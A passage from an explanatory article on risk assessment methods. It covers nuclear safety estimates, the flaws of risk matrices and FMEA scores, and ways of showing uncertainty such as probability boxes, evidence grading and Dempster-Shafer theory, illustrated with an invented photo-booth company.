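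The correction is smaller for the booth because its estimate isn't tiny. If the three steps give a 2% chance of a leak, there is a 10% chance that the analysis is badly wrong, and the chance of a leak in that case is 20%, then the overall chance of a leak is 3.8%, about double the original estimate.

### The nuclear record

Nuclear power is one of the few fields where such estimates can be compared with what happened. In 1975 the US government published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which used event trees and fault trees to analyse accidents. It estimated the chance that a reactor's core would melt at about 1 in 20,000 per year.

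*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) reports 3 to 5 cases of core damage in a total of about 10,000 to 15,000 years of reactor operation worldwide by 2012. That is 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 2,000 per reactor per year, four to ten times the study's figure. At the study's rate, fewer than one case would have been expected, and the chance of three or more would have been about 1% to 4%.

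The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the study examined two American reactors, while the worldwide record includes Chernobyl, which had a very different design. The count also depends on whether the three reactors damaged at Fukushima in 2011 are one case or three. One tsunami disabled the emergency power for all of them, so treating them as three independent failures would repeat the mistake that makes simple multiplication unreliable, which is assuming that linked events are independent.

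Critics had found problems with the study long before Fukushima. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and that nobody could tell whether they were too high or too low. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced in January 1979 that it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable. The industry may have remained overconfident even after that. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that the chairman of the World Association of Nuclear Operators called the industry overconfident in evaluating risk.

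But the Lewis group also praised the method, and could identify particular weaknesses because the study had set out its steps. The study's description of how an accident could happen turned out to be more useful than its estimate of how often one would. It had found that small losses of cooling water and mistakes by operators contributed much of the risk. In March 1979 a valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators misunderstood what was happening and made it worse, and about half the core melted.

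Analysts can count past accidents instead of building a model. The count includes accidents with causes nobody anticipated, but it mixes different designs and eras, and there are few serious accidents to count. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* cites experts who think nuclear reactors differ so much that nobody can assign a risk to a particular plant.

Reactor engineers also have data that AI assessors mostly lack. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) explains that engineers estimate the failure rates of a plant's parts from its own operating and maintenance records. A pump may fail often enough for them to count its failures, even if the core never melts. Breaking the accident into steps therefore replaces an event that nobody has observed at that plant with several that people observe regularly. The booth company could collect similar data for part of its leak by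 recording failed logins and testing its alarm, but it has no comparable records of what thieves intend.

SaferAI's models may at least produce predictions that others can check. One predicts that criminal groups will each carry out substantially more ransomware attacks of a certain kind once AI can solve all the tasks in the BountyBench benchmark. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to see. If it doesn't appear, the researchers will have good reason to revise the model. An increase would not prove the model right, though, because AI and crime are both changing so fast.

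## What goes wrong when likelihood and severity are combined in a grid?

Even if the booth company knew the true likelihood and severity of every failure on its chart, the grid could still rank the failures wrongly, because it uses only the band that each number falls into.

Here are two payment faults, with invented numbers. Overcharging counts as "mid" severity on the booth's scale because customers have to make an effort to get their money back.

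| Fault | Chance per year | Customers overcharged | Expected number per year | Likelihood / severity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a card reader fails | 1.1% | 11 | 0.12 | Mid / mid | Mid |
| B: the payment server fails | 0.9% | 900 | 8.1 | Low / mid | Low |

The company would repair A first, although it should expect B to overcharge about 67 times as many people. This happens because the two likelihoods, though almost equal, fall on either side of the 1% line, and the number of customers doesn't affect the severity band. Basing severity on the number of people harmed wouldn't necessarily help. If "mid" severity meant harm to between 10 and 1,000 people, both faults would still be "mid", and the grid could rank two risks in the wrong order even if they differed by a factor of nearly 100.

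*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells a similar example based on a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency band, so the ten-pound leak gets the higher priority for its more severe spills. But the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the other.

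### Very different risks in one cell

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the best-known critique of these grids, studies their mathematical properties. One problem is "range compression", in which very different risks get the same rating. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary in the petroleum magazine JPT of a paper by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, gives an example in which every loss above $20 million is "catastrophic". A loss just above $20 million then gets the same rating as a $50 billion one, roughly what the Macondo oil well blowout cost BP.

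Cox also found that typical grids can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). For example, a three-by-three grid might have equal bands from 0 to 1, with the top right cell rated "high", the five cells in the left column and bottom row rated "low", and the other three rated "mid". A "high" risk is always larger than a "low" one. But a "mid" risk can be larger than a "high" one or smaller than a "low" one, and either of two risks with the same rating could be the larger. If hazards are spread evenly over the grid, only 12% of pairs consist of one "high" and one "low". The grid will often rank the other pairs correctly too, but a reader can't tell which ones.

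### When the worst harms are the rarest

Cox's most serious finding is that a grid can do worse than chance when hazards become less likely as they become more severe. Suppose likelihood and severity are each measured from 0 to 1, they always add up to 0.75, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. The grid has four cells, and a hazard's priority is "high" if both ratings are high, "medium" if only one is, and "low" if neither is.

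| Severity | Likelihood | Product | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

Every "medium" risk here is smaller than every "low" one. The grid is therefore worse than a coin toss for deciding which of a "medium" and a "low" risk is larger, since it is always wrong and a coin toss would be right half the time.

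The booth's two main failures fit this pattern, since missed smiles are common and mild while a leak is rare and severe. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) expect the same pattern in many situations where people use grids, because organisations work hardest to prevent their worst accidents.

They tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. For frequency, they used Canadian data from 1987 to 1996, mostly on blood donors. They scored severity themselves, from 10 for the mildest infections to 100,000 for HIV and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, so the data met Cox's condition.

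The grid nevertheless put the real infections in the right order. Every "medium" infection had a larger product of frequency and severity than every "low" one, although the products of the "low" ones ranged from 0.003 to 3. The researchers got a reversal only when they generated four artificial hazards that followed the same general trend. Two of these were rated "medium" with products of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real infection, the TT virus, was rated "low" with a product of 3.

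The study suggests that Cox's worst case is possible but not inevitable. The test was weak because none of the 12 infections reached the top two priorities. Vatanpour and colleagues advise against abandoning grids or basing decisions on them alone.

### The only consistent colouring

Cox also worked out what a grid would need to avoid the worst contradictions. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post, explains his three conditions:

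1. Every risk in a top-priority cell is larger than every risk in a bottom-priority cell.
2. A small increase in both likelihood and severity never moves a risk straight from the bottom priority to the top.
3. Equal risks get equal priorities, as far as a grid allows. Cox enforces this only for the top and bottom priorities, because no grid can manage it everywhere.

No grid can completely separate larger risks from smaller ones, because risks of equal size lie along a curve. A 10% chance of harming 10 people, a 1% chance of harming 100 and a 0.1% chance of harming 1,000 all have an expected harm of one person. The curve through these risks slopes across the grid, while the edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical, so some cells must contain both larger and smaller risks than those on the curve.

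The curve for a tiny risk passes through every cell in the left column and the bottom row, since even a terrible harm is a small risk if its likelihood is close enough to zero. None of those cells can therefore have the top priority, and the second and third conditions together force all of them to have the bottom one. With three priorities, a three-by-three grid can be coloured in only one way:

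| | Low severity | Mid severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High likelihood** | Low | Mid | High |
| **Mid likelihood** | Low | Mid | Mid |
| **Low likelihood** | Low | Low | Low |

The booth's grid breaks the second condition. Its cell for low likelihood and mid severity has "low" priority but shares a corner with the cell for mid likelihood and high severity, which has "high" priority. A slight change in both ratings could move a harm near that corner from "low" to "high".

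Cox's colouring would remove that jump, but it would also rate the company's two main concerns, the leak and the smiles missed among older customers, as "low" priority. The leak gets this rating because the bottom likelihood band runs from just under 1% down to almost zero. A grid can't give a severe harm in that band a higher priority without doing the same for harms that are nearly impossible.

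Even this colouring can fail if the top severity band has no upper limit. A 0.9% chance of harming a million people would be rated "low", and an 11% chance of harming 1,000 people could be rated "high", although the expected number of people harmed is 9,000 in the first case and 110 in the second.

All these results assume that the product of likelihood and severity is the correct measure of risk, but Wall (2011) argues in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that risk also depends on how the decision maker feels about the possible outcomes. A small company might fear a 1% chance of losing £1 million much more than a certain loss of £10,000, although the expected loss is the same. It could then reasonably give a rare disaster a higher priority than the product alone would. But this doesn't justify repairing the card reader before the payment server, because a company that especially fears large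 losses has even more reason to start with the server.

### Multiplying the ratings

Some teams turn the bands into scores and multiply them, as engineers do for the risk priority number in FMEA. The product looks more precise than a colour, but the scores are still ordinal, so a severity of 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 4.

A failure's risk rating can depend heavily on the arithmetic used to combine its likelihood and severity. For example, take two invented failures, with both quantities scored from 1 to 5. Failure X is almost certain but trivial, with a likelihood of 5 and a severity of 1. Failure Y has a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 2.

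| Method | X | Y | Worse failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the scores | 5 | 6 | Y |
| Add the scores | 6 | 5 | X |
| Reverse the scales so that 1 is worst, then multiply | 5 | 12 | X (the lower product is worse) |
| Relabel the five steps 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, then multiply | 625 | 125 | X |

All four methods keep the order of the steps on each scale. An ordinal scale provides only that order, so it gives no reason to prefer one method. Teams do differ in practice. Thomas and his co-authors reviewed 30 oil industry papers that recommended grids. JPT reports that five of the papers gave the worst outcomes the lowest scores, while the rest gave them the highest. Most of the 30 also coloured their cells inconsistently.

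A US Army grid that Wall reproduces weights severity at 0.6 and likelihood at 0.4, with no explanation. Wall describes the scores as products, but the printed numbers are sums. Weights like these can change how risks rank in a sum, but in a product they multiply every score by 0.24 and leave the ranking unchanged.

The usual risk priority number multiplies three scores from 1 to 10. Shebl and colleagues, who compared the two hospital teams' analyses, also examined this arithmetic, drawing on earlier work by Bowles. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different results, so 88% of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 never occur. The highest result is 1,000 and the next highest is 900. The results 60, 72 and 120 can each come from 24 different combinations.

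The same small change can also have very different effects:

| | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Product | Product if severity rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 | 256 (up 64) |
| Second failure | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 | 216 (up 24) |

Raising a severity score from 8 to 9 may be the difference between a major injury and something close to death, yet it increases the product by a much smaller percentage than raising the score from 3 to 4. When a rater is unsure between two neighbouring scores, choosing the higher one can therefore move one failure far up the list and barely move another.

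Despite these objections, the *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which covers checks on radiation treatment plans, still uses risk priority numbers, though it acknowledges they are not reliably suited to setting priorities. It also says that averaging several people's ordinal scores isn't justified.

*AI Harmonics* avoids the problem by using only the order of the severity levels. It argues that the distances between psychological, financial and physical harms may not be meaningfully measurable. This is safer than inventing distances, but order alone can't show whether 300,000 missed smiles are worse than one leak.

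### Do grids help the people who use them?

Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, accepts Cox's points but thinks Cox overlooks how people use grids. In Talbot's view, a grid prompts discussion in workshops, which may be more useful than the rating, and helps managers understand the result quickly. Talbot, who helped build software that includes risk matrices, also argues that any risk in the top ten needs attention, so it hardly matters whether it is third or fourth. A later article by Talbot compares testing a poorly defined grid in isolation to testing a drug's lethal dose in a laboratory, which doesn't reflect how people use the drug.

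Clear definitions help, but they can't remove the reversal. The two payment faults have exact likelihoods and clear bands, and the grid still ranks them in the wrong order. The two hospital teams scored the same process very differently, so Talbot is also optimistic in expecting independent teams with good definitions to reach similar rankings. Failures X and Y show that adding the scores can give different priorities from multiplying them, contrary to his claim that the two methods agree.

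He has a stronger case when he says that people shouldn't use a grid to decide how to spend money. His example is a leaking pipe in an office kitchen, where somebody might slip. The risk is low, but so is the cost of a plumber. Cox agrees that grid categories are a poor basis for allocating resources. Deleting the booth's pictures every night might likewise be worth doing, whatever priority the grid gives to a leak of the pictures, because it costs so little.

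The claim that grids communicate well is easier to test. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people in the UK. Participants saw one or two imaginary flood risks and answered 18 questions comparing them, such as which risk's likelihood had been reduced the most. The bands were uneven, as in the UK's National Risk Register, with each likelihood band about five times as high as the one below.

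In the first experiment, people who saw a standard grid averaged 7.60 correct answers, and people who read a short paragraph instead averaged 7.21. The difference wasn't statistically significant. People who saw a grid whose cells grew larger towards the top right did significantly better than those who read the paragraph, but they averaged only 7.75.

In the second experiment, people who saw the bands numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 averaged 7.61, and people who saw them numbered 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 averaged 10.39. The improvement remained when the researchers left out questions that people could answer by reading the new numbers directly. Readers of plain text also benefited. They averaged 10.91 with the new labels and a separate key, compared with 10.32 for the standard grid, so most of the gain came from the labels rather than the grid.

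Most of the participants had never worked with a grid, and a grid might be more useful with 20 risks on it than with two. The experiments also measured understanding rather than the quality of real decisions. Thomas and his co-authors reported in 2013 that they could find no published study showing that grids improve risk management decisions. The new labels would also mislead readers of a chart like the booth's, which defines its severity bands in words, because nobody has established that "high" is five times as bad as "mid".

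Colour can also distort people's choices. The Winton Centre, the Cambridge group that ran these experiments, found that people preferred changes that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to have this preference. At the booth, reducing a miss rate from 11% to 9% would move it out of the "high" band. Reducing it from 40% to 12% would leave it in that band, although it would prevent 14 times as many missed smiles.

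### Repairing the grid

Krisper would replace grids with numerical ranges and simulations. This is the better choice when a team has usable numbers. For example, multiplying likelihood by the number of customers is enough to rank the two payment faults. Numerical methods help less with the leak, because its estimated yearly chance ran from 0.05% to 24% when the staff broke it into steps. They could still show how far that range overlaps with the ranges of other risks.

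Teams that keep the grid can make each band ten times as wide as the one below, on both scales, then number the bands and add the two numbers to get the priority. Adding is valid here because each step up a scale now stands for a tenfold increase. The payment server falls one likelihood band below the card reader (0.1% to 1% instead of 1% to 10%) but one severity band above it (100 to 1,000 people instead of 10 to 100), so the two faults tie. Their risks differ 67-fold, so a tie is still crude, but it is better than putting them in the wrong order. Risks with neighbouring priorities can still be ranked in the wrong order, but only if they differ by less than a factor of ten.

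This works only if the priorities follow the sums of the band numbers. Vatanpour and colleagues used tenfold bands but did not colour the cells according to those sums. If they had, the TT virus would have scored 7 and the two artificial hazards that outranked it would have scored 6 each.

Wisakanto and colleagues define likelihood bands that mostly span a factor of ten each, and give everyday examples to help assessors choose among them, but some of the examples are in the wrong band. Their table lists being dealt a straight flush in poker as more likely than four of a kind, although a straight flush is over 15 times rarer. An assessor who relied on those examples could easily be off by one band.

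The car industry has replaced the risk priority number with tables of "action priority". AIAG (2019), an American industry group, announced a new FMEA handbook, written with its German counterpart, that uses these tables. VDA QMC (2023), the German association's quality centre, lists the replacement among the handbook's changes. SAE International's engineering standard *J1739* (2021) has also introduced the method.

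Instead of multiplying its three scores, a team looks them up in a table that gives a high, medium or low priority. Quality Digest (2020) explains the advantage with two faults. One can kill the customer but rarely escapes inspection, and it scores 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection. The other is a minor annoyance that inspectors seldom catch, and it scores 3, 8 and 10. Multiplying the scores gives 240 for both faults. The old method handled this with a separate rule that any severity of 9 or 10 needed attention, while the new tables give severity the most weight, then occurrence, then detection. Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number* says the team must find a way to reduce the risk or improve its controls when the priority is high, and should do so when it is medium.

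The tables remove the invalid arithmetic, but they still sort a thousand combinations into three priorities, so very different risks will get the same priority. Their weights also reflect judgements about cars, so an audit team would need its own table and would have to decide openly how many excluded customers matter as much as one person whose face is exposed.

Weather services have a different problem, because one storm can turn out mild or disastrous. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, show that a grid can miss the more dangerous of two forecasts. Suppose a grid ignores any outcome with a likelihood below 10%. One forecast gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain, and another gives an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse. The first forecast produces no warning and the second produces a yellow one, although the first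 has a 27% chance of at least moderate rain.

They solve this by defining the bands as "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme". The forecaster rates the likelihood of each, and the service issues the highest warning that any of them triggers. The first forecast then becomes 27%, 18% and 9%, and its warning can't be lower than the second's.

The booth company could treat a leak in the same way instead of choosing between the typical and the worst case. If the yearly chance of a leak were 2%, the invented figures given earlier for its consequences would give a 2% chance of at least £10,000 of harm, a 0.2% chance of at least £500,000 and a 0.02% chance of £20 million.

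The company would still have to decide which likelihoods are too small to matter. Taggart and Wilke's lowest likelihood band never triggers a warning, because otherwise a warning would always be in force. In their rainfall example that band ends at 10%, a cutoff that would be far too high for a £20 million leak.

They also provide formulas for scoring forecasts against the weather that follows, so that forecasters can expect the best score by reporting the likelihoods they believe. A weather service can score its forecasts many times a year, but at a 2% yearly chance, the booth company would wait 50 years on average for its first leak.

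## How can a chart show how little is known?

The booth's chart rates the likelihood of a leak as "low", but this is only a guess. Auditors can show how little they know by giving a range instead of a single rating, by grading the evidence, or by recording the evidence for a harm separately from the evidence against it. All of these methods make the chart longer, and some take a lot of specialists' time.

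### Ranges instead of single numbers

The simplest range is an interval, such as the 0.05% to 24% a year that the booth's staff reached by breaking the leak into steps. Intervals also let analysts do without assumptions they can't defend. For example, the company's login check and its download alarm each fail 10% of the time. If nobody knows how their failures are related, the analyst can still say that

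max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ chance that both fail ≤ min(p, q),

where p and q are the two failure rates. Here the chance lies between 0% and 10%, and it reaches 10% if the safeguards always fail at the same moments.

The severity of a leak needs something more detailed, because a leak can end in many ways. Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003), in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describe a probability box. It consists of two curves, which give the lowest and highest chance that a quantity stays below each possible value. Three points on such a box for the leak might be (all the booth's numbers are still invented):

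| Harm to customers from a leak | Lowest chance that the harm is no greater | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 70% | 95% |
| £500,000 | 95% | 99.8% |
| £20 million | 100% | 100% |

If these are the only three possible outcomes, the average harm is between £73,500 and £1.13 million. The earlier estimate of £254,000 lies within that range but doesn't show how wide it is. However, somebody has to supply two numbers for every point instead of one. Wisakanto and colleagues liken their likelihood bands for AI to this kind of analysis.

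A range can also describe a person's beliefs. The statistician Peter Walley defined such a range through bets. The lower probability of a leak is the most you would pay for a ticket that pays £1 if the leak happens, and the upper probability is the least you would sell one for. Someone who knows a coin is fair might buy or sell a ticket on heads for 50p, while someone who knows nothing about the coin might refuse to buy for more than 10p or sell for less than 90p. Walley didn't consider such a gap irrational. His approach also doesn't assume a fixed true probability, so it suits a leak whose likelihood changes as attackers learn.

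The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a belief expressed as a range of probabilities to a committee. Each member holds one precise probability that fits the evidence, and the range covers all the members' probabilities. When new evidence arrives, each member revises their probability separately, which can have odd results.

Suppose the staff allow any chance from 0% to 100% that the picture server is secure. A test then gives a result ten times as likely from a secure server as from an insecure one. The range is still 0% to 100%, because the result doesn't change a starting chance of 0% or 100%, and the updated chances in between still cover the whole range. If the staff had started with 1% to 99%, the same result would have changed the range to about 9% to 99.9%. A team that enters "anything is possible" in a chart may find that no test ever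 narrows the range.

Evidence can even widen a range of probabilities, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose the staff think it exactly 50% likely that a contractor has copied some pictures, and a monitoring tool of completely unknown accuracy reports that he has. He is guilty if the tool is always right and innocent if it is always wrong, so the estimate widens from 50% to a range of 0% to 100%. It would widen just as much if the tool had cleared him. Critics think a report from such a tool should not change the estimate. Defenders reply that the range is like the opinions of a committee whose members have each reasoned correctly from a different view of the tool.

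The width of an estimated range doesn't reliably show how much evidence is behind it. An engineer could write "2% to 3%" after studying ten years of records or after making a quick guess.

### Grading the evidence

In 2009 the risk researchers Roger Flage and Terje Aven proposed grading the evidence behind a risk estimate separately from the estimate itself. Uncertainty is low if the assumptions are very reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts broadly agree, and the models are known to predict well. It is high if even one of these conditions clearly fails, for example if the data is missing or the experts disagree. Anything in between is medium.

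*On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* (Goerlandt and Reniers, 2016) found these rules ambiguous, because if one bad item makes uncertainty high, it is unclear what should count as medium. Later researchers reworded the scheme. In one version, a single condition is enough for either "low" or "high", so a row with good data and poor assumptions could get any of the three grades. In another, all four conditions must hold for either grade. If each kind of evidence is either good or poor, 14 of the 16 possible combinations then come out as medium.

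Goerlandt and Reniers prefer to grade each kind of evidence by itself:

| Evidence | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Plenty of it, with few errors and a reliable source | Little of it, with many errors or an unreliable source |
| Models | Many different tests agree with the model | Few tests, or results far from the model's |
| Judgements | More than 75% of peers support them | Less than 25% of peers support them |
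| Assumptions | Most peers would make the same ones, and they have little influence on the result | Few peers would make them, and they largely determine the result |

They would also allow separate grades for likelihood and severity. In shipping, for instance, engineers can simulate the damage from an accident accurately but are very unsure how often accidents happen, and one combined grade would hide this difference. Separate grades also let readers decide what to trust, since some rely more on data and models and others more on experienced judgement.

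The scheme has two weaknesses. Peers can agree on an assumption and still be wrong, as the many forecasters who underestimated AI's progress showed. Goerlandt and Reniers also grade each assumption by averaging its popularity with its influence. An assumption that everyone shares and that determines the whole result would then be graded "medium", the same as an eccentric one that hardly matters, though the shared one is far more dangerous. Their other diagram handles this better because it marks each risk with a star whose colour depends on how far the result could move if the most troublesome assumption were wrong.

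Aven's *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context* gives a rule for using such grades. Food is safe if the probabilities of harm are small enough and the knowledge supporting them is strong enough. By that rule, the booth company couldn't call its picture server safe just because the staff had written "low".

NUSAP, devised by Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, is an older and more detailed scheme. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, includes it in its guidance on uncertainty. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. For the leak, the numeral could be 1.1%, the unit per server per year, the spread a factor of 22 either way, and the assessment "probably too low", because the figure covers only attacks.

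Pedigree describes how people produced the number. Raters give it from 0 to 4 points on several criteria. PBL's example is for data on emissions, but its four criteria also work for the booth:

| Criterion | Question | Missed smiles (invented) | Leak (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy representation | How close is the thing measured to the thing that matters? | 3 | 2 |
| Empirical basis | Did anyone measure it directly? | 3 | 1 |
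| Methodological rigour | Is the method well established? | 3 | 2 |
| Validation | Has anyone compared it with independent measurements? | 1 | 0 |
| Total out of 16 | | 10 | 5 |

An educated guess scores 1 for empirical basis, and crude speculation scores 0. Adding up the scores can mislead, as a risk priority number can, because a well-established method can offset a complete lack of checking. PBL also describes a "kite diagram", which keeps the criteria separate. When there are several raters, the area within the lowest scores is green, the area between the lowest and highest is amber, and the rest is red. A wide amber band shows that the raters disagree, which an average would hide. One harsh rater can greatly shrink the green area, so the diagram can also show that area without that rater's score.

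The pedigree scores are most useful when an estimate has several parts. PBL suggests plotting each part's score against its contribution to the spread of the result. If every doubling within a range is equally likely, the chance that an attack on the booth's server succeeds accounts for 71% of the variance in the logarithm of the leak estimate. The chance of an attack accounts for 26%, and the chance that the thief gets usable pictures for only 3%. Even if the chance of getting usable pictures were a guess, a better estimate of it would barely narrow the result. The company should start by improving its estimate of the chance that an attack succeeds, which is poorly supported and contributes most to the spread.

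### Belief and plausibility

Lohn proposes using Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical treatment of evidence from the 1960s and 1970s, for AI risks. Unlike ranges and grades, it can show which way the evidence points. He explains it with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden.

You know that one of the six faces is a star, so the *belief* in a star, meaning the degree to which the evidence supports it, is 1/6. Only two faces are certainly not stars, so the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6. If you have to estimate the chance of rolling a star, you might go by the three faces you have seen and say 1/3. The gap between belief and plausibility comes from the three hidden faces, and would disappear if you looked at them.

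For an AI catastrophe, Lohn would have each expert divide 100% among certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, this gives [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and plausibility is the first plus the third. Lohn calculates probability as the first number divided by the sum of the first two, so very different states of knowledge can yield the same probability:

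| Harm, no harm, ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

An expert who gives the upper set of numbers claims to have all the relevant evidence and finds that most of it points away from harm, while an expert who gives the lower set has hardly any evidence. If both told a minister only "25%", the minister would think they agreed.

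People who give very different probabilities might also agree more than they seem to. In the 2023 forecasting project, the concerned experts' median began at 25% and the sceptics' at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have had a belief of 0.05%, if the sceptics had much more evidence against a catastrophe and the concerned experts were almost entirely ignorant. This is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the forecasters the questions needed to test it.

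Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence for the harm is and how strong the evidence against it is. Asking these two extra questions takes little effort. He admits that the answers would still be attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that analysts have had more practice with probabilities.

His formula for probability is less convincing. Suppose you had seen only one face of the die, and it was a star. The triplet would be [1/6, 0, 5/6], and the formula would give a probability of 100%. Splitting the unknown 5/6 equally between star and blank would give 58%, which is much easier to defend. Plausibility also has limited use for ranking harms, because it is close to 100% for any harm that nobody has investigated, so a chart sorted by it would have the least-studied ones at the top.

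### Combining the experts' evidence

Lohn also shows how to combine answers from several experts. Suppose two of them are 15% and 20% sure of a catastrophe. The result depends enormously on what they mean by the rest:

| Meaning of the other 85% and 80% | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Either | 32% | 100% |
| "It won't happen" | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
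| "It won't happen" | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

If the rest is ignorance, the two experts don't contradict each other. The evidence for a catastrophe fails only if both experts' evidence fails, and the chances of that are 0.85 for one and 0.80 for the other. The combined belief in a catastrophe is therefore 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32.

If each expert assigns the rest of their belief to no catastrophe, the two partly conflict. Multiplying their numbers gives 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe, 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe, and 0.29 for conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other two numbers by 0.71 so that they add up to 1. Yager's rule counts the 0.29 as ignorance instead.

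Dempster's rule can produce absurd results when the conflict is strong. Suppose two people are investigating how the booth's pictures got out. One is 99% sure that a contractor took them, and the other is 99% sure that a hacker did. Each gives the remaining 1% to a database left open by mistake. The database is the only explanation they share, and multiplying their beliefs in it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule divides this by 0.0001, so the database gets 100%, though both investigators thought it very unlikely to be the cause. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh made this objection with a similar example. Yager's rule gives the database 0.01% and leaves 99.99% as ignorance, which is a sensible sign that the investigators should talk to each other.

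Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. Two people who have read the same three articles don't have twice as much evidence as one. When experts share evidence like this, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which is similar to averaging. If two experts are each 70% ignorant and have beliefs of 4.5% and 6%, pooling gives a belief of 5.2% and leaves their ignorance at 70%. Dempster's rule gives 7.8% and cuts the ignorance to 50%. The organiser therefore has to find out what each expert has read before choosing a rule.

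Ferson and colleagues note that Dempster's rule is controversial. Walley (1999) argues in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* that belief functions can't represent some common kinds of uncertainty and that sets of probabilities are more general. This hardly matters for an audit chart, because the team can record the evidence for and against a harm without combining it, and a reader can see any conflict directly.

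### The leak's row, redrawn

The booth's chart doesn't need all of these methods at once. A range, a grade, the main assumption and the most useful next piece of evidence would tell a manager most of what is missing:

| | Leak, as first rated | Leak, redrawn | Missed smiles, customers over 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One booth for one year | The picture server for one year | One photo |
| Likelihood | Low | 0.05% to 24% | 9% to 23% |
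| Knowledge | Not stated | Weak: staff estimates that nobody has checked | Fairly strong: 15 misses in 100 test photos |
| Main assumption | Not stated | Leaks come only from outside attacks | The people in the photos resemble real customers |
| Evidence that would narrow the range | Not stated | Hired testers try to break in | More photos, and a count of misses at working booths |
| Priority | Mid | Mid or high | Low or mid |

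The two ranges have almost the same upper limit, but they are different kinds of range. The range for smiles is a 95% confidence interval from a count, and the range for the leak comes from combining the staff's most extreme guesses. A chart should label which kind each one is, or readers will compare them as if they meant the same thing.

The chart should include the main assumption because the whole estimate may depend on it. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a safety assessment may become invalid when its assumptions about a system fail. ClarityCheck's open database showed that the booth's assumption is doubtful, so even 24% may be too low.

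The redrawn row also shows whether a test is worth running. Earlier, the testers put the chance that an attack succeeds at 5% to 10%, which greatly narrowed the range for the leak's likelihood, to between 0.25% and 8%. The priority would still be "mid or high", because the range still includes the 1% line between the "low" and "mid" likelihood bands. To settle the priority, the testers would have to show that an attack succeeds less than 1.25% or at least 20% of the time.

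Filling in the full row takes longer than writing "low", and doing it for 50 failures could take weeks. A team could fill in the full row only for severe failures and for those whose priority depends on where in the estimated range the true value falls.

### Can one number do the job?

Many Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, would say that the extra columns are unnecessary because any action implies a probability. Suppose a security measure costs £2,000 a year and would prevent leaks that each do £254,000 of harm on average. If the company cares only about average cost and refuses to pay, it is acting as if the yearly chance of a leak were below 0.8%, whatever range it has written down. But the refusal fits any probability below 0.8%, so it doesn't reveal a precise one.

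In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities. For example, a person is offered two bets, one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. One bet loses £10 on heads and wins £15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of £5. But if the person's range for the probability of heads is 0% to 100%, each bet by itself could be worth anything from −£10 to £15, so they might refuse both and miss the guaranteed £5.

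Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other critics found a decision rule for probability ranges that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in a correction.

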